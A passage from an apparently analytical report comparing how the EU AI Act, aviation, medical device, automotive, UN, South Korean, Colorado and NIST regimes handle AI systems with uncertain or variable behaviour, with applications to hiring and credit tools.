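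The link can also be indirect. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives the example of an incorrect medical analysis by an AI system. On this view, a provider could not avoid reporting just because a doctor or dispatcher acted on the output before the harm occurred. The guidance is a draft, but the Act's own definition includes incidents that a system "indirectly" leads to.

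Proving that a particular update caused a particular failure is harder. If an update raises the rate of wrong rankings from one to two in 1,000, about half of the later mistakes would have happened anyway, and nobody can tell which ones. This uncertainty doesn't affect the incident report, because Article 73 requires a link to the AI system, not specifically to its latest version. But it could matter a great deal if the company and its supplier argue about who should pay.

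Changing a system after an incident can also destroy evidence of the cause. The provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities, yet Article 20 may require immediate correction. The provider can resolve this conflict by stopping use of the system, saving the logs and settings, and sending a short first report before repairing anything. The supplier of a hosted model could still change or withdraw the version involved, so the written agreement should oblige the supplier to keep that version available after an incident.

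### Does the Act regulate a fixed product?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents undermine regulation that treats AI systems as static artefacts whose effects depend on human users. In their view, rules built around a particular model or system will probably miss risks that arise only when agents operate in the real world, and occasional checks do not enable authorities to supervise agents or intervene in their actions.

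Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) write in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulation assumes companies can foresee and control the risks they create, but that some risks appear only when parts from several companies work together.

Articles 9 and 72 of the Act already require the provider to keep assessing risks and checking compliance throughout the system's life. Nannini and colleagues think the existing framework addresses the risks of agents in principle. They report that the draft risk management standard requires providers to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is.

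The reply is right about the provider's duties. A provider that assessed its recruitment agent in December 2027 and never reviewed it again would breach the Act, whether or not anyone had modified the agent. The criticism is weak for a tool with a narrow task, a fixed model version and monthly reviews.

A new conformity assessment requires an identifiable change, and a system whose memory grows gradually may never undergo one large enough. The rules can also miss problems that arise when systems are combined. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide when to alert nurses on the ward. A planned update improves the first system's estimates for elderly patients, but the second was tested with the old estimates and may now give worse warnings. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification. Article 72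 requires providers to analyse interaction with other AI systems where relevant, but the provider of the warning system may not know about the update.

Articles 9 and 72 apply only to systems already classified as high-risk. If a general office agent starts ranking job applicants while sorting a manager's inbox, no provider may have intended or assessed that use. Schnurr concludes that the rule on changed purposes does not suit this situation well, because it depends on a decision by a person or company.

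Speed is the other problem, and Gardhouse and colleagues are largely right about it. A monitoring rule that takes three months to detect a doubled failure rate may be tolerable when a recruiter reads each application before rejecting anyone. An agent that sends the rejections itself could do the same damage in an afternoon, and the authority might first learn of it from an incident report 15 days later. Providers can limit how many actions an agent may take without approval and stop it automatically when its behaviour changes sharply. Articles 9 and 14 give authorities grounds to demand such limits, but the Act does not specify how quickly a provider must detect a problem.

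## How other laws treat uncertain behaviour

The AI Act lets providers set its most important limits, including how often a system may fail and how quickly someone must notice a rise in failures. Regulators of aircraft, medical devices and cars have dealt with dangerous products for much longer. None requires proof that a system will never fail, but they differ widely in the evidence they accept that it is safe enough.

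### Aircraft: failure targets and traceable software

European and US guidance for large aircraft links the severity of a failure to how often it may happen:

| Effect of the failure | Highest average probability per flight hour | Usual software level |
|---|---|---|
| Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million | B |
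| Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |

Engineers can calculate how likely a pump or sensor is to fail from records of how often these parts break, but they don't do this for software. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, explains in its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning that conventional safety assessments treat only hardware as subject to random failure. A mistake in a program is a development error, and developers keep the risk of such errors low by following a process that is stricter when the possible consequences are worse.

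Aircraft software certification depends on traceability. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes how the main standard, DO-178C, applies it at level A. Every system requirement must lead to software requirements, source code and tests, and every piece of code must lead back to a requirement. Code without a requirement counts as a certification defect, even if it works.

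Learned models do not fit this approach well. SAE International and EUROCAE point out in a presentation of their draft standard for machine learning, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), that a machine produces a model's detailed design, and nobody can trace that design directly to what the aircraft needs. An engineer can explain why a program compares the altitude with 500 feet, but not why one of a network's million parameters is 0.31 rather than 0.29.

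Code coverage checks, which show whether tests have run every part of a program, also lose most of their value for neural networks. The code that runs a network is largely a few loops that multiply and add, so processing a single image may run nearly all of it. The network's behaviour depends on its parameters, which these checks don't examine.

Zietsman adds that sampling makes tests unrepeatable. This is true of language models but matters less for the models currently being considered for aviation. An image recogniser with fixed parameters, running alone on its own hardware, can be fully deterministic. The main problem in aviation is how the model will respond to untested images.

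### What EASA proposes for machine learning

EASA's concept paper sets out "learning assurance", a process for showing that a trained model works well enough. In the usual V-shaped diagram of development, engineers work down from requirements to code and back up through tests. Learning assurance extends the V to a W by adding stages for data and training. EASA developed this process with the company Daedalean.

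The applicant must first define the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the model should work. For a camera that helps pilots find the runway, these might include distance, height, visibility and the angle of the sun. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) notes that EASA wants evidence that this domain has no safety gaps, and suggests dividing the domain into small boxes and checking each one. Five conditions with ten ranges each produce 100,000 boxes, and ten conditions produce 10 billion, so the method soon becomes impractical.

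Mathematical proof can sometimes cover what tests can't, because it applies to every input in a defined range. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how researchers used a program called Reluplex to prove ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. This was feasible because the networks were small and took only a few numbers as input, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. Similar proofs would be hard for a system that screens CVs, because a CV can't be reduced to a comparable list of numbers and nobody has a formula for "qualified".

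If a safety assessment needs a failure probability, EASA's concept paper suggests estimating it from the model's error rate and adding a margin for unfamiliar data:

$$E_{out} \le E_{in} + \text{generalisation gap}$$

Here *E<sub>in</sub>* is the error rate on the development data, *E<sub>out</sub>* is the rate to expect in operation, and the generalisation gap is a limit on how much worse the model could do on new data. Suppose the runway camera misses the runway in 1 of 10,000 images, and the applicant can show that the gap is at most 2 in 10,000. The applicant then has to assume an error rate of 3 in 10,000 in the safety assessment. At ten images a second, that is about 11 misses an hour.

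One missed image may be harmless, so the designer could treat the function as failed only after five misses in a row. If the misses were independent, this would happen less than once in a trillion hours. But images taken a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so low sun that hides the runway in one will probably hide it in the next. EASA gives a similar warning about duplicate components and asks applicants to check that the components' errors are uncorrelated. It also admits that linking machine learning error rates to the probabilities in safety analyses is difficult and needs more research.

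EASA's most effective precaution may be to limit what depends on the model. It will initially accept no machine learning components at levels A and B, which are for components whose failure could cause the worst accidents. The draft from SAE International and EUROCAE sets the same limit, and covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use.

The concept paper requires continuous assessment after approval. The applicant decides in advance what data to record, which target values and thresholds to use, and how long each evaluation period lasts. This resembles the monthly alarm for the recruitment tool, except that an aviation authority reviews the plan.

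In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications that it says responds to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves generative AI for later (Avionics and Testing Innovations, *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, 2025). A second proposal is meant to apply the specifications to individual areas of aviation. Neither appears to be final as of early December 2026.

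In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and systems that operate with little or no human supervision. The standard ED-324 was still a draft on 2 October, with publication planned for 31 December, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026). The standards bodies had earlier aimed to publish it in June, and received about 1,800 comments in the first ballot.

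In aviation, a tool that helps engineers develop or check aircraft software may need its own qualification under the DO-330 standard. If the tool changes, the applicant must analyse which parts of the earlier evidence still hold, and if only its environment changes, they must show that the new environment is equivalent to the old one. Zietsman calls this a default of invalidity, meaning that old evidence counts only if someone shows that it still applies.

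In a paper for a conference in September, EASA (2026) proposed that AI tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs, but warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

### Medical devices: assuming that the software will fail

Manufacturers of medical devices manage risk under ISO 14971, an international standard that both EU and US regulators recognise. Its steps run from identifying hazards and estimating risks to collecting information while the device is in use, and are much the same as those in the draft European standard for Article 9 of the AI Act. ISO 14971 also leaves the manufacturer to decide what risk is acceptable.

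Software posed a problem for this method long before language models, because nobody could estimate how likely an undiscovered programming error was to cause harm. The first edition of the medical software standard IEC 62304, from 2006, therefore required manufacturers to assume a 100% probability that software would fail when classifying it by risk.

If a manufacturer must assume that its insulin-dosing software will fail, it can't argue that wrong doses are rare. It has to consider what happens after a wrong dose, and might add a separate mechanical limit to the pump. This approach works for both deterministic and random software. Its drawback is that improving the software doesn't lower the assumed probability of failure, which is the same for a program that fails once in a million uses as for one that fails once in ten.

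Outside reviewers check the manufacturer's judgement for many medical devices. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear or approve most higher-risk devices before they can be sold.

### Change control plans

Medical device manufacturers in the United States generally need new permission for a significant change. This requirement is a heavy burden for software that improves as data accumulate, so the FDA lets manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan in their application. Ropes & Gray (2024) describes the changes in such a plan as pre-authorised. The FDA issued its final guidance in December 2024 and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that the final guidance covers AI in general, whereas the draft covered only machine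 learning.

The procedure works like this:

1. The manufacturer describes each change it plans, such as retraining the model on images from a new type of scanner.
2. It writes a protocol that fixes the data, the retraining method, the tests, the pass criteria and how it will inform users.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device and can authorise both.
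5. The manufacturer later makes the change and runs the tests in the protocol. If the new version passes, the manufacturer releases it without another application. If it fails, the old version stays in use.

According to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*, predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) are available for all three main routes to the US market. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

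An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software guides people with little ultrasound training in moving the probe to get a usable picture of the heart. In one study supporting the authorisation, eight nurses without ultrasound expertise used it to scan patients, and five cardiologists judged the quality of the images. The manufacturer's application included a plan for controlling future changes to the software. The FDA also requires such a plan for similar devices, and the plan must specify the metrics, acceptance criteria and analytical methods for testing those changes.

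The method works well for learned models like Caption Guidance because the task is narrow, cardiologists can judge the result, and the manufacturer controls the model. It works less well for a language model rented from a supplier, because the FDA expects manufacturers to describe specific changes, and a company can't do this for its supplier's next model. The AI Act's exception for planned changes has the same problem.

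### Generative AI in medicine

The FDA has approached generative AI mainly by asking for advice. In November 2024, its Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed how to evaluate devices that contain generative AI before sale, manage their risks and monitor them once sold. In November 2025, the committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health. The FDA had not authorised any of these mental health devices by then, although it had authorised more than 1,000 devices with other kinds of AI. The committee's advice does not bind the agency or manufacturers.

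Some generative tools are exempt from these rules. US law exempts certain software that supports doctors' decisions if the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendation. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance to relax its policy towards some software that gives the doctor a single recommendation instead of several options. EASA's proposal on tools relies on the similar idea that uncertain output is less dangerous if a competent person can check it. In both cases, the protection depends on that person having the time and information to check.

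The draft of Annex 22, an addition to the EU's guidance on good practice in drug manufacturing, is much stricter. As quoted by ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, the draft covers models that give identical outputs for identical inputs, and says models that "might not provide identical outputs" should not be used in critical applications.

This is the clearest rule on non-deterministic behaviour in any of these regimes, and it is easy to enforce, but it is poorly targeted. It could allow a deterministic model that always overlooks the same kind of cracked vial while excluding a more accurate model whose output varies slightly at random. The draft's requirement that a model perform at least as well as the process it replaces is more useful. It would rule out the deterministic model if human inspectors usually notice those cracks.

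### Cars: hazards without a fault

Car manufacturers have long used ISO 26262, a standard for dangers that arise when something breaks or contains a design error. This proved insufficient for automated driving, because a car can behave dangerously even when every part works as specified. For example, it may brake hard on a motorway because its camera mistakes a cyclist painted on the back of a van for a real one.

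ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of hazard. It starts from the possibility that the intended function is itself inadequate, or that drivers misuse it in foreseeable ways. The manufacturer looks for triggering conditions, such as the painted van, and sorts situations into four groups:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car handles a marked crossing correctly | The car brakes for painted cyclists |
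| **Unknown** | Situations nobody has considered, but which the car would handle | Situations nobody has considered, and which would cause a crash |

Engineers reduce the known hazards by improving the design or restricting where the car may drive itself. They look for unknown hazards through simulation, test drives and data from the road. Some will always remain unknown, so the manufacturer has to argue that what remains is small enough. The recruitment tool's treatment of applicants with two surnames was an unknown hazard until somebody noticed it.

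ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends two road vehicle safety standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, to AI. It covers inadequate outputs from AI components as well as errors and hardware faults, and includes guidance on data, testing and monitoring. It doesn't set a single acceptable error rate for AI in cars. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

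### Building a safety case

A manufacturer can bring all this evidence together in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a claim and divides it into smaller ones until there is evidence for each. For an automated taxi, part of it might look like this:

- **Claim:** the taxi does not pose an unreasonable risk to pedestrians at night in this city.
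- **Supporting claim:** it detects pedestrians early enough to stop. The evidence comes from track tests in the dark, simulations and 2 million kilometres with a safety driver.
- **Supporting claim:** if the camera fails, radar and a separate braking system can still stop the taxi. The evidence comes from tests with the camera switched off.
- **Assumption:** the taxi never exceeds 50 km/h. If the company raises the limit, the first supporting claim needs new evidence.

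This structure, unlike a test with a single pass mark, lets a reviewer see which evidence supports which conclusion and challenge the weakest part of the argument. It also suits variable behaviour, because a claim can be about a failure rate.

People who set out to argue that a system is safe may find reasons to believe it. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found the safety case full of errors and concluded that those involved had generally assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The quality of a safety case therefore depends on the independent people who try to refute it.

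### The UN rules on automated driving

The United Nations has adopted this approach for driverless vehicles. Its vehicle regulation forum approved the new rules on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules appear in two parallel texts: a Global Technical Regulation, which countries may incorporate into their own law, and UN Regulation No 185, under which authorities approve vehicle types. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, Regulation No 185 covers vehicles including cars, buses and lorries.

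Under the Global Technical Regulation, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must:

- run a safety management system, which covers how the company itself identifies and controls risks;
- test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads;
- document a safety case for the entire driving task;
- monitor vehicles after release and report on their safety.

The vehicle must also record safety-relevant data about its automated driving, according to Connected Automated Driving.

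Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the rules set no single performance figure that every vehicle must reach. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained during the negotiations that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever reviews the safety case. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

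Even without an official figure, everyone involved can compare automated cars with human drivers. In the United States, about 1.2 people die in traffic for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need about 250 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that its cars do no worse. One car driving day and night at 30 miles an hour would take 950 years to drive that far, but a fleet of 1,000 would take about one year. The manufacturer can also count minor crashes, which are much more common. Crashes are hard to hide, and insurers, police and hospitals record many of them, so monitoring can eventually correct an overconfident safety case.

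### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Like the EU's law, it covers AI across sectors and puts heavier duties on certain uses, which it calls "high-impact" AI. These expressly include evaluations that significantly affect people's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan decisions, so the recruitment tool would very probably qualify.

Article 34 requires companies that offer high-impact AI, or products and services based on it, to:

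- draw up and operate a risk management plan;
- explain, as far as technically possible, the system's results and the main criteria behind them;
- have a plan to protect users;
- ensure that people manage and supervise the system;
- keep documents that show what they did to make it safe and reliable.

Article 32 separately requires that risks be identified, assessed and reduced throughout the life of the largest models, which the government defines by the computing power used to train them.

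None of the duties in Article 34 mentions outputs that vary between runs. The article has no equivalent of the AI Act's "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so a company could write a risk management plan for the recruitment tool without ever running the same CV twice. The article also doesn't address results decided by chance, for which an explanation of "the main criteria" would be misleading.

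Penalties are also milder than in the EU. Administrative fines go up to 30 million won, less than €20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing them. For now, the act's main effect is probably to make companies assign responsibility for risks and keep records.

### Colorado: from risk management to notice and review

Colorado dropped its risk management duties for high-risk AI before they took effect. In May 2024 it became the first US state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI. The law would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to have a risk management programme and complete annual impact assessments. The state first postponed the law's start date from February to 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

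Colorado replaced its AI Act after concerns about overregulation, including pressure from the Trump administration, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The new law is due to apply from 1 January 2027. As of May, a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

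Colorado's SB 26-189 covers automated technology that materially influences important decisions about people, including hiring. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* explains that it focuses on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. The new law drops the 2024 law's duty of care and annual impact assessments. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that only the attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The attorney general must also adopt rules on the disclosures by 1 January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*.

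These duties don't address variable outputs either, but human review can help people affected by them. An applicant who scores 64 by chance doesn't have to prove that the tool usually gives 71, because a person can look at the application again. However, only people who ask for a review benefit. If a fault causes 5,000 applicants to be rejected and 50 ask for a review, the other 4,950 stay rejected, and the new law doesn't require anyone to look for the fault in advance. Other laws against discrimination in employment and lending continue to apply.

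### What the NIST framework adds

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary. Its four functions are govern (assign responsibility), map (describe the system and its context), measure (assess the risks) and manage (act on them). NIST states that the framework does not prescribe risk tolerance, so each organisation decides how much risk it will accept.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework matters more when a law refers to it. Colorado's original act named it as a basis for deployers' risk management programmes and gave companies that followed it a possible defence, but those provisions disappeared with the act. Texas's AI law still lets a company that discovers its own violation defend itself by showing substantial compliance with the framework's generative AI profile. Contracts can also require companies to follow the framework.

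NIST goes somewhat further than the Korean and Colorado laws on variable outputs. Under its framework, reliability is part of trustworthiness, and organisations should document how far test results apply beyond the test conditions. The 2024 generative AI profile lists false but confident output as a risk, including answers that contradict the model's earlier output in the same context. Neither document requires a particular number of runs or a maximum failure rate. The framework is a reasonable checklist for the maker of the recruitment tool, but it gives little help in deciding whether 0.2% wrongful rejections is too many.

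### Which solutions would work for hiring and credit

Several of these methods don't depend on physical accidents, and authorities could use them for recruitment and credit tools without much adaptation.

Change control plans are the strongest candidate. The maker of the recruitment tool could adopt one now, but it can't copy the outside review, and without that review it could write a protocol that nearly any model would pass. Authorities could review a sample of such plans, starting with those for the tools that process the most applications. For hosted models, they would also have to accept plans that specify the tests precisely but describe the new model only in general terms.

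Those plans would be more effective if they adopted aviation's rule that old evidence lapses unless someone shows that it still applies. The rule puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to use the new model. Zietsman suggests that the written instructions controlling an AI system should likewise state when they expire and what evidence would renew them. He is promoting his own framework for such documents, and clear instructions do not make a model follow them. But an expiry condition takes almost no effort to add and would at least prompt a new test.

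A safety case could also work well. It would need evidence for a claim such as "The tool does not wrongly reject applicants with foreign degrees more often than others", just as it would for a claim about pedestrians. A trade union or an equality body could be the sceptical reviewer that the Nimrod case lacked. The four groups in ISO 21448 are equally useful, since most unfair rejections happen without any technical fault.

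The approach that transfers best to high-risk AI systems is to limit what depends on the model. EASA keeps machine learning out of the functions whose failure would have the worst consequences. An employer could similarly let a tool suggest which applications to read first, but not let it reject anyone. This protects applicants only if recruiters also read the applications the tool does not put first.

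The numerical targets are much harder to transfer. A target per flight hour makes sense because investigators can identify crashes, count them and find their causes, and the comparison with human drivers works for the same reason. Wrongful rejections of job applicants are hard to identify and count, because the applicant often doesn't know the rejection was wrongful and the employer never sees how well that person would have done the job.

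A lender can measure only some of the errors made by a credit-scoring tool. It can count how many of its borrowers default, but it doesn't learn how many rejected applicants would have repaid. It could estimate this by approving a small random sample of them. If it lent to 200 people whom the tool would have rejected and 150 repaid, it could estimate that 75% of such applicants would repay, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The lender might lose money on the other 50, and some of those borrowers could end up worse off, so the loans should be small.

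An employer could do something similar by interviewing a random sample of applicants below the cut-off, with interviewers who don't know the scores. It could also measure how often two recruiters disagree about the same application. These measurements would give the "process it replaces" a failure rate, which an authority would need to set a limit. Until such figures exist, limits as precise as aviation's would look rigorous but have little evidence behind them.

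### The regimes compared

The entries for aviation and drug manufacturing describe proposals and drafts. The last column refers to different outputs for the same input.

| Regime | Evidence demanded | Who sets the threshold | How it handles changes | Does it permit random behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Risk management, tests against thresholds set in advance, documentation | The provider, for most Annex III systems | New assessment after a substantial modification, with an exception for planned changes | Yes, if the system still performs consistently; the Act doesn't define this |
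| Aviation (EASA) | Learning assurance, coverage of the operating domain, cautious failure estimates | The regulator, according to severity | The applicant must show that earlier evidence still applies | Not settled; current proposals leave out generative AI |
| Medical devices (US) | Risk management file and performance data | The manufacturer proposes, and the FDA reviews many devices | New application, or a change control plan that the FDA has authorised | No general ban |
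| Drug manufacturing (EU draft) | Tests showing that the model is at least as good as the process it replaces | The manufacturer, with that process as the minimum | Review of each change and, where necessary, new tests | Not in critical applications |
| Automated vehicles (UN) | Safety case, safety management system, three kinds of tests | The manufacturer argues that the risk is reasonable, and an authority judges this where approval is necessary | Safety management and monitoring after release | No specific rule; the overall risk counts |
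| South Korea | Risk management plan and records of safety measures | The company | Continuing risk management, without a new approval | Yes; Article 34 doesn't mention it |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Notices, records and human review | Nobody; there is no risk threshold | No annual impact assessment | Yes; the main duties don't address it |
| NIST framework (voluntary) | Whatever the organisation decides to measure and document | The organisation | Regular monitoring and reassessment | Yes; the generative AI profile mentions contradictory answers |
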